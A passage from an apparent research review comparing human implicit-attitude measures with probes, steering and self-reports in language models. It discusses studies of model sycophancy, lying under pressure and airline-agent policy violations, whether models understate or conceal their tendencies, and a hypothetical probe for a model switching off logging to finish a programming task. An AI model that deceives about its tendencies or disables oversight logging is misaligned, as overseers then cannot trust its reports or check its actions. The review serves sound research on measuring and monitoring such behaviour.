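| C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The average falls from 8 to 6 in both cases, but the ratings line up with the probe scores only if the report was edited. Even then, the model might be judging how pleasant the tasks sound without using its own preferences. To rule this out, researchers would also need to change the state while keeping the tasks the same.

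Steering can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state. If researchers steer the model towards dislike and its rating falls, the report depends on that state or on something close to it. They should also ask for ratings of unrelated things, since steering may make everything the model writes more negative. If the rating does not move, they should weaken the correction and steer at several strengths. A researcher who steered only weakly along Gemma's duty direction would have wrongly concluded that its ratings did not depend on that direction.

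## Measures that ask different questions

Two measures can disagree even when neither is noisy and nobody alters their answers, because they may measure different things. On the Modern Racism Scale, people report whether they agree with statements about politics and society. A priming task records how they react to photographs of strangers. Someone could feel uneasy at some of the faces and still sincerely reject every statement, without having a second attitude.

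Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, list differences between typical direct and indirect tests other than directness itself. Questionnaires present statements, ask for broad opinions, and record a number on a scale. Indirect tests present single words or pictures, ask for simple classifications, and, in most cases, record response times. A researcher who compares a questionnaire with an IAT changes all of these features at once, and can't tell which change lowers the correlation. Payne and colleagues call the similarity of two tests in these respects their structural fit.

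Psychologists who study memory had already faced this problem. They compared tests of deliberate recall with indirect tests, such as completing word fragments, and found that many things affected one kind of test but not the other. The tests differed in so many ways that researchers couldn't tell why. In 1989 Daniel Schacter and colleagues proposed using the same fragments in both tests and changing only the instruction, so that people would complete a fragment either with the first word that came to mind or with a word they remembered studying. Payne and colleagues wanted an equivalent for attitudes.

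### Rating the same faces directly and indirectly

They adapted the Affect Misattribution Procedure, which already produces ratings instead of response times. In the indirect version, participants rated a Chinese character as usual and tried to ignore the Black or White face that came before it. In the direct version, they rated the face and tried to ignore the character. Both versions used the same photographs and the same four-point scale. In the first study, 75 students completed both versions, along with the Modern Racism Scale and the 20-item Attitudes Toward Blacks scale.

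| | Modern Racism Scale | Direct face ratings | Indirect face ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes Toward Blacks scale | .68 | .25 | .25 |
| Modern Racism Scale | | .26 | .24 |
| Direct face ratings | | | .64 |

The direct face ratings agreed with the questionnaires no better than the indirect ratings did, which would not be expected if directness were what mattered, since the questionnaires are also direct. The two kinds of face rating, one direct and one indirect, correlated at .64, almost as highly as the two questionnaires. The reliabilities of the face ratings were .69 and .71, so correcting for random error would raise the .64 to about .91, but would raise the correlations between face ratings and questionnaires only to about .3.

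The second study, with 48 students, added a feeling thermometer and versions of the tests that used group labels such as "African Americans" and "Whites" in place of the faces. Payne and colleagues ranked the pairs of tests by similarity in advance. Indirect ratings with labels correlated at .65 with direct ratings of the same labels, at .48 with the thermometer and at .38 with the Modern Racism Scale. Indirect ratings with faces correlated at .48 with direct ratings of the faces but only .21 with the Modern Racism Scale. Across all ten pairs, the rank correlation between similarity and agreement was .90. The ten correlations come from the same people and overlapping tests, so they provide less evidence than ten independent correlations would, but agreement clearly rose with similarity.

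Similar tests may agree only because they share method variance. To check for this, Payne and colleagues gave 66 students the direct and indirect versions of the task on two topics, race and drinks (photographs of beer and water). Direct and indirect ratings correlated at .44 for race and .41 for drinks. Correlations between the two topics were all between −.20 and .03, even when the procedure was identical, so the procedure alone evidently doesn't produce the agreement.

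That check cannot detect an effect of the particular photographs. If a participant found several of the White men handsome, her direct and indirect scores would move in the same direction, for reasons that might have little to do with race. The .65 for group labels in the second study cannot be explained this way, since no photographs were involved.

### Matched tests under pressure

The fourth study tested whether pressure to appear unprejudiced could still make the results of two matched tests diverge. Payne and colleagues asked one group of students to answer honestly, even if their opinions weren't "politically correct", and asked another to watch for bias in themselves. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at .71 in the first group and .31 in the second. The average ratings hardly differed between the groups, because students under pressure moved their direct ratings towards equality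 whether they had favoured White or Black faces on the indirect test.

The MODE model predicts this kind of correction, and its size can be estimated roughly from the published standard deviations. Each extra point on the indirect test went with about 1.2 extra points on the direct one in the honest group, but only about 0.3 in the group under pressure. In the earlier formula for MODE, that would be a correction of about 70% towards equal ratings. The variation in direct ratings that the indirect test did not predict had a standard deviation of about 0.4 in both groups. Students therefore need not have differed in how much they corrected, because a uniform correction also lowers the correlation if it shrinks the evaluation in people's answers and leaves the noise unchanged.

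The study also gives a rough idea of how much the measures disagree when people answer honestly on matched tests. Correcting the correlation of .71 for measurement error, using the reliabilities from the first study, would raise it to about 1, leaving no disagreement for a second attitude to explain. But the honest group had 35 students, and the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from about .49 to .84, so a moderate gap is quite possible.

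Pressure changed students' direct ratings of the faces but had no detectable effect on their indirect ratings. Payne and colleagues cite this in reply to another objection, that students in the indirect version simply rated the faces despite the instruction not to. If they had, both versions would be direct and their agreement would be unsurprising. The result is reasonable evidence that students controlled the two kinds of rating differently, although a study of 71 people could easily miss a small effect.

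### The correspondence principle

Payne and colleagues' argument extends an older one about attitudes and behaviour. After Wicker found that the two correlated only weakly, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that many studies had compared a general attitude with a specific act. According to their correspondence principle, an attitude predicts behaviour well only if researchers measure both at the same level of generality. For example, someone's attitude to jogging is a better predictor of how often they jog than their attitude to good health, which predicts it only weakly.

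Ajzen and Fishbein define correspondence by four elements: the target of the behaviour, the action, the context and the time. "Do you like exercise?" leaves most of these open. "Do you intend to jog in the park this week?" specifies all four. A researcher can match it by counting the respondent's jogs in the park that week.

Correspondence is about the content of two measures, whereas structural fit also covers their format. An IAT on jogging and a rating of jogging could correspond closely but have poor structural fit, because the IAT records response speed and the rating records an opinion.

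### Asking people to predict their IAT results

Another way to improve the match is to ask people about the test result itself. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked participants to predict their scores on IATs about five pairs of social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, whether the experimenters described the test as measuring true attitudes or associations learned from the culture. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 exact replications in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* and found accurate predictions in every one, although they note that Hahn had run or closely supervised all of them. Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023) report similar accuracy for two other indirect measures in *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*.

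People are good at predicting which of the five tests will show a stronger preference, but worse at predicting how strong each preference will be. The same participants systematically underestimated and mislabelled their results (Goedderz, 2023). A person might predict a "slight" preference, receive feedback that it is "strong", and be surprised despite having got the order right.

People could predict the correct pattern without looking inward. Someone who knew only which groups most people react to negatively could get much of the order right. People may also start from their ordinary opinions and guess that the test will agree. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi ran a larger follow-up whose results did not match those of Hahn's group. Unlike Hahn's group, they asked for explicit attitudes after the predictions, but further studies ruled out this change as the reason for the difference.

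*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* describes large experiments that give some support to the second possibility. Participants formed new attitudes during the experiment, and their implicit and explicit attitudes sometimes diverged. When they did, participants' predictions of their scores on the indirect test went, on average, in the direction of the explicit attitude. The association between predictions and scores was 0.38 standard deviations when the two attitudes agreed, but only 0.11 when they diverged. If people had simply read off their implicit attitudes, their predictions should have been about as accurate in both cases. They appear to have some insight into their implicit attitudes, but they also fill gaps with what they already believe about themselves.

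Asking people for a prediction can change their later answers too. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that after predicting their IAT results, people reported preferences closer to their implicit ones and admitted to more bias. A researcher who wants to know what people would ordinarily report therefore has to ask them before mentioning the prediction.

### Specific questions and broad traits in language models

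The mismatch between questions and behaviour is often even larger in research on language models. Many studies give a model a personality questionnaire and then test its behaviour on some task. The questionnaire usually covers the Big Five, a set of broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Even in people, such traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours at more than about .20.

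Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the Big Five with questions based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which are about attitudes and intentions towards one particular act. A Big Five item might be about whether the model is cautious, while the corresponding planned-behaviour question is about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about .47.

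The study tested 11 models on four tasks. One was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another measured sycophancy through the model's willingness to go along with others. A third tested honesty through the confidence the model expressed in its answers at two stages, and the last was a version of the IAT covering six topics. For each task, every model was run about 54 times with different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), random seeds, system prompts and questionnaire versions. The correlations are across runs of the same model, so they show whether runs with different answers also differ in behaviour.

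When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks at .40 on average. The best Big Five traits managed .06 or .07. But the result depended heavily on the shared conversation:

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Consistency of behaviour between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
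| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation vanished because the models behaved differently once the questionnaire was no longer in their context. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, even without being told to, so the questions had influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Unstable self-reports cannot be the main reason the correlation vanished, because the models' answers to the sycophancy questions were fairly consistent between sessions (.59).

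Separate sessions are therefore the better test of the correspondence principle. In those sessions, the specific questions were clearly better than the Big Five at predicting honesty, but not sycophancy, and at most slightly better at predicting risk-taking. When the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a significantly positive correlation. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models character descriptions made their self-reports more stable, but did not restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

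The implicit bias result needs more caution. Models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias behaved in a more stereotyped way, and Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress bias backfire. But implicit and explicit measures usually correlate positively in people, and the scoring may explain the result more simply. Each task used two versions of the questionnaire about different policies, and the sign of the behaviour score depended on the policy.

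If the two policies were opposites, as they were in the card game, a model might rate its intention to sort without bias at 6 and its intention to follow stereotypes at 2, then make the same stereotyped choices every time. Its behaviour might count as −0.5 for the first policy and +0.5 for the second. The correlation between intention and behaviour scores would be −1 even though the behaviour never varied. This would also explain why behaviour was so consistent between sessions. The model would still be more biased than it claimed, but the correlation would not mean that stronger intentions went with more bias.

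### Naming the categories in a test of Straattaal

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of Dutch with many words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. Its word for money, for example, is "doekoe" instead of the standard Dutch "geld". The study examined how strongly people and models associate Straattaal with migrants.

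The 83 human participants took an IAT that paired Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with and without a migration background. They also rated both varieties on sliders. Both measures showed a strong association on average, but they correlated at only .19 across participants (p = .09).

Seven models completed an indirect task, assigning each word in a list to one of two names, and then answered the same rating questions as the people. The two measures correlated at .58 when the word task did not mention the categories. When it named the language varieties and the backgrounds, as the ratings always did, the correlation rose to .67. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that it rose because the tasks had become more alike, which is what structural fit would predict.

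The rise is too small to support a strong conclusion. The correlations use about 21 data points, because each model answered with no perspective specified, as a Straattaal speaker and as a non-speaker. With 21 points, a correlation of .58 has a 95% interval of roughly .20 to .81. Oldenhof and colleagues don't report a test of the difference, and they give the second correlation as .73 in a later comparison. Telling the models to answer as a speaker or non-speaker could also have raised both correlations by shifting the two measures in the same direction. So the gap between .58 in models and .19 in people isn't good evidence that implicit and explicit measures agree better in models.

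A further experiment shows that a closer match doesn't guarantee a higher correlation. Forty people did the same word task as the models, and their results did not correlate significantly with their ratings. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, they gave every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. They had probably recognised the categories and sorted by them deliberately, with or without labels. Because so many scores were identical, there was little variation that could correlate with the ratings.

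### Reading a probe before and after the question

Neither of these studies used probes, but Martorell and Bianchi did. Their design makes it possible to change when the probe is read without changing the conversation. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 100 conversations per model.

A rating given after a question and a probe score taken before it may not refer to the same moment, so Martorell and Bianchi compared the rating with probe scores from several places. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changed for each increase of one standard deviation in the probe score. Each range covers the averages for the four states.

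| Where the probe was read | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Average over the response before the rating question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| First token of that response | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Start of the answer to a question about the response's length | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Start of the next response in the original conversation | −0.02 to 0.04 |

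In the second row, readings from single tokens before the question agreed with the rating about as weakly as the average over a whole response did. This addresses the possible objection that such an average is a different kind of reading from a single token. Only the reading at the start of the answer to the rating question agreed clearly more closely with the rating.

The earlier figure of 2.0% of variance explained, a correlation of about .14, is for the probe applied before the question. It is an average over the 13 of 32 combinations of model and state with a significant positive association. When the probe was applied after the question, there were 19 such combinations, and it explained an average of 13.6% of the variance, a correlation of about .37. Both averages leave out the combinations where the measures agreed least, so they overstate the agreement between probe and ratings.

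Besides shifting the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, the rating question changed which conversations scored high. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of .50. The reading after the rating question correlated at only .12 with the reading at the same position after the user's real next message, so it was a poor guide to what the probe would have read without the question.

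This resembles Hahn and Gawronski's finding that predicting an IAT result changes what people report, but it is more extreme. Their participants' explicit preferences moved closer to their existing preferences on the indirect test, whereas most of the models' earlier ordering disappeared.

### What the better match may consist of

The closer agreement after the question could be a case of structural fit, because both measures then concern the same moment. But it could also arise because the probe partly detects the number the model is about to print, since the activations at the start of the answer belong to the computation that produces the digit. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this. In Payne and colleagues' studies, by contrast, people rated a face in one block of trials and a character in another, and neither answer was part of the other.

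Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by reversing the scale, so that 9 means very sad and 0 means very happy. The probe's score should then rise as the model's rating falls if the probe detects wellbeing, but should still rise with the rating if it detects the digit the model is about to write.

The steering results suggest that the link is partly causal. Pushing a model towards one end of a state instead of the other changed the matching rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state. For the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Martorell and Bianchi also steered along 20 random directions. The probe's direction changed the rating more than any random direction in four of eight cases, but in the other four at least one random direction had as large an effect. A strong push may therefore move some ratings almost regardless of its direction.

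The ratings were also not very specific to the state they were meant to measure. A rating of interest, for example, should be more strongly associated with the interest probe than with the other three. The matching probe had the strongest association in only 9 of 32 combinations, when about 8 would be expected by chance. Wellbeing ratings matched their own probe most often, in 5 of 8 combinations, but in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Overlap between the probes explains little of this, because most of their directions were not very similar.

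It also made little difference whom the question was about. The model's rating of its own state had an association of 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of "the assistant", which is arguably the same subject, and 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user. For focus, the association with its rating of the user was stronger. The four ratings also tended to rise and fall together, although the probe scores did not. The simplest interpretation is that a rating partly reflects how well the conversation seems to be going, whichever state or participant the question is about.

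Larger models better distinguished themselves from the user in their ratings, and their ratings of different states were less correlated. But each rating matched its own probe no more closely than in smaller models.

Martorell and Bianchi list several limits of their study. All the conversations were in English, lasted ten turns and had a simulated user. They asked about each state in only one wording and did not let the models reason before answering. They also ran compressed versions of the models, which could have affected both measures. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

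### Emotion probes in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, offers a comparison with a much more capable model. It describes Mythos 5 as settled and content in interviews about its circumstances, but unusually sceptical of its own self-reports. The model repeatedly asked Anthropic to check these reports against evidence of its internal states.

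Anthropic has made one such check with emotion probes. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic read the probes only after the question and found at most moderate correlations with numeric ratings of sentiment. Martorell and Bianchi's own correlation at that point was roughly similar, at about .37. Without an earlier reading, the comparison can't show whether the ratings track a state that existed before the question.

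The way a question is introduced also affects probe readings. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos* that the probes showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when the question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The introduction may have changed the model's state, or the probes may have responded to the friendly tone. Either way, a probe reading from a welfare interview is a poor guide to the model's state while it debugs code for a user.

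### How much disagreement matching removes

The results all point in the same direction, but in each case something else changed along with the match:

| Comparison | Correlation with a poorer match | Correlation with a better match | What else may explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect face ratings with race questionnaires or direct face ratings | .24 to .25 | .64 | Reactions to particular photographs |
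| Model honesty with Big Five traits or specific questions, in separate sessions | At most .07 | .53 | A few models may account for most of it |
| Models' word pairings with ratings of Straattaal | .58 | .67 | Chance |
| Mood probe with rating, before or after the question | About .14 | About .37 | The probe may detect the coming digit |

For racial attitudes in people, a poor match between the implicit and explicit measures probably explains much of the usual low correlation between them. Payne and colleagues varied the match while keeping nearly everything else the same, and their control for method variance supported this explanation. Studies that compare an IAT with the Modern Racism Scale are therefore weak evidence for two separate attitudes. Matching does not remove the effect of social pressure, and it has not been shown to remove all disagreement on other topics.

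Matching the measures more closely has so far explained less of the disagreement in language models than in people. Specific questions clearly helped on only one task when the sessions were separate. Reading the probe after the question improved agreement, but the shared variance was only 13.6%, and some of it may come from the answer itself. Still, it is too early to attribute the remaining disagreement to hidden states, because nobody has yet matched a probe and a self-report as carefully as Payne and colleagues matched their ratings.

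None of these measures concerns a goal. A goal would have to hold across many situations, which makes correspondence harder to achieve. Suppose developers ask a model whether it supports human oversight, and compare its answer with a probe trained on cases where a model switched off logging to finish a programming task. The question is general and the probe is narrow, so the two could disagree even if both were accurate. To match the two, the developers could ask whether the model would switch off logging in that kind of task, or keep the general question and combine probe readings from many situations in which oversight interferes with the model's task.

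## Whether a measure picks up the person, the culture or a character

An indirect test can be reliable and well matched to a questionnaire and still measure something other than the test-taker's own attitude. Someone who grew up watching films in which most of the criminals were Black may be quick to pair Black faces with bad words, whether or not she dislikes Black people. Her IAT score would then reflect the films, and if it disagreed with her self-report, that would not be evidence of a hidden attitude.

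Language models learn from text that is mostly about others, so the same doubt applies to probes. For models, it also applies to self-reports.

### Apples and candy bars

Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, argued that IAT scores reflect the associations people have been exposed to in their environment, not the ones they endorse. In one experiment, 81 students took an IAT that compared apples with candy bars. Over 90% of them associated apples more closely with pleasant words. But when 40 of them rated both foods on a feeling thermometer, as many preferred candy bars as preferred apples, and about a third had no preference. The IAT's correlations with this and other direct ratings ranged from −.10 to .16. All the students then chose an apple or a Snickers bar to keep, and slightly under half took the apple. The direct ratings predicted their choice,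 but the IAT did not.

Karpinski and Hilton's explanation is that Americans hear almost nothing bad about apples but often hear that candy bars are fattening and rot your teeth. A student can know all this and still prefer the Snickers.

In another experiment, they tried to change the associations themselves. Students studied 200 pairs of words for a supposed memory test. One group always saw "elderly" with a pleasant word and "youth" with an unpleasant one, and the usual IAT preference for youth shrank in this group. Their direct ratings were no different from those of students who had seen the opposite pairs.

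This second experiment is weak evidence. Karpinski and Hilton took no direct ratings beforehand, so they had a better chance of detecting a change on the IAT. The two groups' final IAT scores, taken alone, did not differ significantly (p = .12). The pairs used the same pleasant and unpleasant words as the IAT, so practice could explain some of the effect.

### Extrapersonal associations

Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, made the objection more precise. They call an association extrapersonal if it is available in memory but neither contributes to the person's own evaluation of an object nor comes to mind just because the person encounters that object. For example, a man with a peanut allergy may know that most people enjoy peanuts. That knowledge could make it easier for him to pair peanuts with pleasant words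 on the IAT, even though peanuts alarm him.

Karpinski and Hilton count an association as a person's attitude only if the person endorses it. Olson and Fazio don't require endorsement, and they accept that people can have attitudes they would rather not have. In their view, if a man's first reaction to Black strangers is unease, that is his attitude, even if he disowns it.

About 80% of White participants show some negativity towards Black people on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), compared with about 50% on priming measures. Black participants do not favour their own group on the IAT, although they do on other measures. Both patterns would make sense if the IAT picked up how society portrays Black people. The IAT's category labels may bring this general knowledge to mind more than the individual faces in a priming task do.

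Olson and Fazio therefore designed a "personalised" IAT. It replaces "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like", and drops the error messages, since only the participant can say what they like. In two experiments, White participants showed less racial prejudice on this version than on the standard IAT. In two more, its scores correlated more strongly with self-reported attitudes and intentions than standard IAT scores did.

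But the new labels may have changed the task more than intended. A participant who sees a face and the words "I like" might simply decide whether she likes the person, which would turn the test into a timed rating scale. Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen found evidence of this in *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test Increases Explicit Evaluation of Target Concepts*, which covered 58 topics and six further studies, with a total sample of 15,667. People were more likely to evaluate the items on the personalised version, instead of categorising them as instructed. The personalised version may therefore agree better with self-reports because the two tasks are more alike, and the better agreement doesn't necessarily mean that Olson and Fazio removed outside influences from the score.

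### Asking what other people think

If the IAT picks up what people know about their culture, people who think their society strongly favours White people should show a stronger preference for White people on the test. In *The associations in our heads belong to us*, Nosek and Hansen (2008) examined this in seven studies. They asked people how they themselves felt about two groups or objects, and then how American society or the average person felt about them.

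| Topic | Participants or sessions | IAT and own attitude | IAT and perceived cultural attitude | Own and perceived cultural attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White Americans | 142 | .31 | .00 | −.02 |
| Peanuts and shellfish | 235 | .51 | .10 | .16 |
| John Kerry and George Bush | 365 | .63 | .20 | .34 |
| Black and White Americans | 218 | .37 | −.09 | −.09 |
| Candy bars and apples | 371 | .37 | .03 | .07 |
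| 58 topics (medians) | 5,728 | .35 | .08 | .15 |
| 95 topics (medians) | 100,063 | .36 | .04 | .09 |

Of the five smaller studies, only the one on Kerry and Bush found a significant correlation between the IAT and the perceived cultural attitude, and people's own attitudes can explain it. Bush supporters tended to think other people preferred Bush too. If people's own attitudes were the only link between the two measures, the expected correlation would be .63 × .34, or .21. The observed correlation was .20.

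In the race data from the 58-topic study, people's answers about how the average person felt varied more than their answers about their own feelings, so the low correlations are not due to everyone giving the same answer about the culture. Their answers about the culture were also consistent with each other. Those who thought society favoured White people tended to expect employers to prefer White applicants (r = .51).

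Nosek and Hansen's results are hard to reconcile with Karpinski and Hilton's claim that the IAT is independent of the attitudes people report. In the largest study, IAT scores and self-reports were positively correlated on all 95 topics. Even for apples and candy bars, the correlation was .37. Karpinski and Hilton's thermometer correlation of .16 came from only 40 people and has a 95% interval of about −.16 to .45, so chance may explain some of the difference.

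The wider objection still stands, though, because it is about exposure rather than beliefs. Someone could have absorbed thousands of negative images of Black people without being able to say how biased their society is. Nosek and Hansen accept this, and distinguish cultural knowledge, which people can report, from cultural experience, which may shape people's associations in ways they can't trace. Their studies are evidence against contamination of the IAT by cultural knowledge, but they suspect that cultural experience is a large part of what the test measures.

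They do not regard that as contamination. The disagreement is clearest over an experiment in *The influence of experimentally created extrapersonal associations on the Implicit Association Test* (Han, Olson and Fazio, 2006). Participants learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another bad. Some then watched a video of children who preferred the bad one. These participants called the children's answers silly, but their IAT scores shifted toward the children's preference.

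Han and colleagues concluded that the IAT had picked up information that was not part of the participants' attitudes. According to Nosek and Hansen, people can reject a claim when they think about it and still be affected by the association it leaves in memory. They hold that an association belongs to a person, wherever it came from, if it is present in her mind and influences what she thinks, feels or does.

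So the dispute is partly factual. It depends on whether the children's opinions affected how participants later treated the two objects, which an IAT score alone cannot show. If the opinions had no effect, Nosek and Hansen would have little reason, by their own criterion, to call the association an attitude.

### The bias of crowds

In 2017 Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed that implicit bias is better understood as a property of places than of people, an idea they called the bias of crowds. An individual's IAT score is unstable from one session to the next, but regional averages change little from year to year and are related to racial disparities in those regions. On their account, a person's surroundings make some associations easier to bring to mind than others. Individual scores therefore fluctuate as people move between situations, while a region's average stays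 stable because its mix of situations changes slowly.

Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in 2020 that a noisy measure of stable individual biases would produce the same pattern, because noise cancels out in an average. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the variance in scores comes from differences between regions and 99% from differences within them, and that researchers test 2,000 people in each region one year and a different 2,000 the next. The variance within a region adds only 99/2,000, or about 0.05 points, to the variance of its average, so the regional averages for the two years should correlate at about 1/1.05, or .95.

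| Source of the 99% | Correlation between one person's scores on two occasions | Correlation between regional averages in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% lasting differences between people, 59% noise | .41 | .95 |
| All noise | .01 | .95 |

The regional figure is the same in both rows, so stable regional averages can't show whether individuals have lasting biases. The individual retest correlations are more informative, and they favour Connor and Evers. Cunningham and colleagues' students all attended the same university, so regional differences can hardly explain why their scores correlated at about .32 between sessions.

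Payne's group could answer that each student has her own friends, housemates and favourite programmes, and that these influence her at every session. This is possible, but influences that stay the same across sessions would be very hard to distinguish from an attitude.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A probe score averaged over thousands of prompts will be very stable even if each reading mostly depends on what the prompt is about, so its stability would not show that the score describes the model.

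### Self-reports about AI assistants in general

A language model's statement that it would never lie under pressure could be a description of AI assistants in general, since the model was trained on a great deal of text about them. By contrast, few people would suggest that someone who says she likes apples is just reporting her culture's opinion of them.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. They ran six small and mid-sized models, and three frontier models once with reasoning and once without, which gave 12 entries.

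Each evaluation has several conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model behaved in a certain way in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, the model answers exam questions and a user then insists on a different answer. The conditions are school and university subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. They then asked the model to predict its rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements. The correlation could be high if the model correctly predicted that it gives in more often in law than in chemistry, even if its predictions were too high or too low overall.

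The most important comparison is with the generic-subject control, in which the model gets the same information but is asked about "capable AI agents in general". A model with special knowledge of itself should do better when asked about itself.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | .16 |
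| Its own measured record, asked about itself | .19 |
| The same record, given to another model | .28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | .24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | .35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

When the models could see the exact items, they predicted their own behaviour about equally well whether the question was about them (.24) or about AI agents in general (.28), and the difference could easily be chance. The .35 overstates the case against self-knowledge, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise in each. In the fairer comparison, between single models, a model's answers correlated at .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with the behaviour of other models.

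Nosek and Hansen made nearly the same change to their question and got a very different result. When they asked about the culture's feelings instead of people's own, the median correlation with the IAT across 95 topics fell from .36 to .04. The two studies are not exactly parallel, because Nosek and Hansen's correlations run across people, so anything everyone has in common doesn't affect them. Blandfort and Pawar's run across situations within one model, so they can be higher simply because the model's answers reflect which situations are difficult for every model.

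Blandfort and Pawar also checked how much a model's answers add to a prediction from other models' behaviour. Plain self-reports added nothing detectable (.04, with an interval from −.06 to .14), while answers based on the exact items added a little (.12, from .05 to .20). That small gain could come from slight self-knowledge or from general skill at reading the items, which would help to predict any model.

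### How much there was to predict

A low correlation is weak evidence about self-knowledge if the measured rates are mostly noise, or if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much each problem limited the results.

Blandfort and Pawar accounted for noise by calculating a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor could be expected to reach. The sycophancy evaluation used only 20 questions per subject, so the measured rates depend partly on luck. By the earlier attenuation formula, the ceiling is the square root of the rates' reliability. They excluded cases where the reliability was below .5 and those where a model never misbehaved, which left nothing to rank. In the remaining cases, predictions from the exact items reached a median of 27% of the ceiling, so noise is not the main reason the predictions were poor.

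To find out how much of a model's behaviour was its own, they compared it with that of the other models:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = .72 and c = .9, the share would be 1 − .64, or 36% of the reliable variation.

The estimates ranged from about .04 to about .97. The lowest was for accuracy on exam questions, where models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could have almost no advantage. The highest were for an evaluation in which the model works as an airline's booking agent and customers press it to break company policy, so that evaluation is a much better place to look for self-knowledge.

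In the airline tests, models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior somewhat better than their answers about AI agents in general. Self-predictions correlated at .11 with policy violations and .22 with how often the model passed the customer to a human, compared with −.09 and .02 for the generic predictions. But other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behavior about as well (.24 and .21), and each of these averages comes from only seven conditions per model, which also makes the .97 imprecise. The models also saw only the opening of each task, so they had to guess how a long conversation would go. This evaluation was too small to detect any self-knowledge the models may have had.

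Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, plain self-reports from frontier models were only .02 more accurate than those from smaller models, with an interval from −.12 to .17, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

### What first-person questions change

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general lowered the rates they predicted in the six evaluations of harmful behaviour. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation and 9 when they had the exact items. For accuracy on exam questions, where a high rate is good, asking about "you" raised their predictions. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so the finding needs confirmation, but the size and consistency of the shift make it believable.

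Under the MODE model, the explanation would be that the language models know their own tendencies and have learned to understate them. Blandfort and Pawar looked for hidden knowledge with a list experiment, a technique from survey research. The language model gives only the number of listed behaviours it would engage in, so its answer doesn't reveal which ones. In a preliminary test with the six smaller models, the estimates had an average correlation of .00 with behaviour. This is some evidence that the models were not concealing accurate predictions, although a trained habit of denial might persist in the new format.

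These results concern how often a model does something across many situations. A model might still be able to report a state that is active while it is answering, such as a concept researchers have injected into its activations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate of behaviour differs from such a state because no single run of the model represents it. If they are right, self-reports of goals are more doubtful than self-reports of current states, because a goal also has to hold across situations.

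### Emotion directions and fictional characters

Even when a probe measures a current state, that state may not be the assistant's. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2026 that directions for emotions in a Claude model track the emotions of any character in the text, not only the assistant's. If the model is writing a story about a terrified sailor, a probe for fear can give a high reading although nothing has happened to frighten the assistant. A user's description of a panic attack might also raise the reading.

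We would expect this of a system that learned by predicting text, because to continue a story, a model has to represent what each character feels. If a researcher builds a probe from passages about frightened and calm characters, nothing in the labels ties the probe's direction to the assistant.

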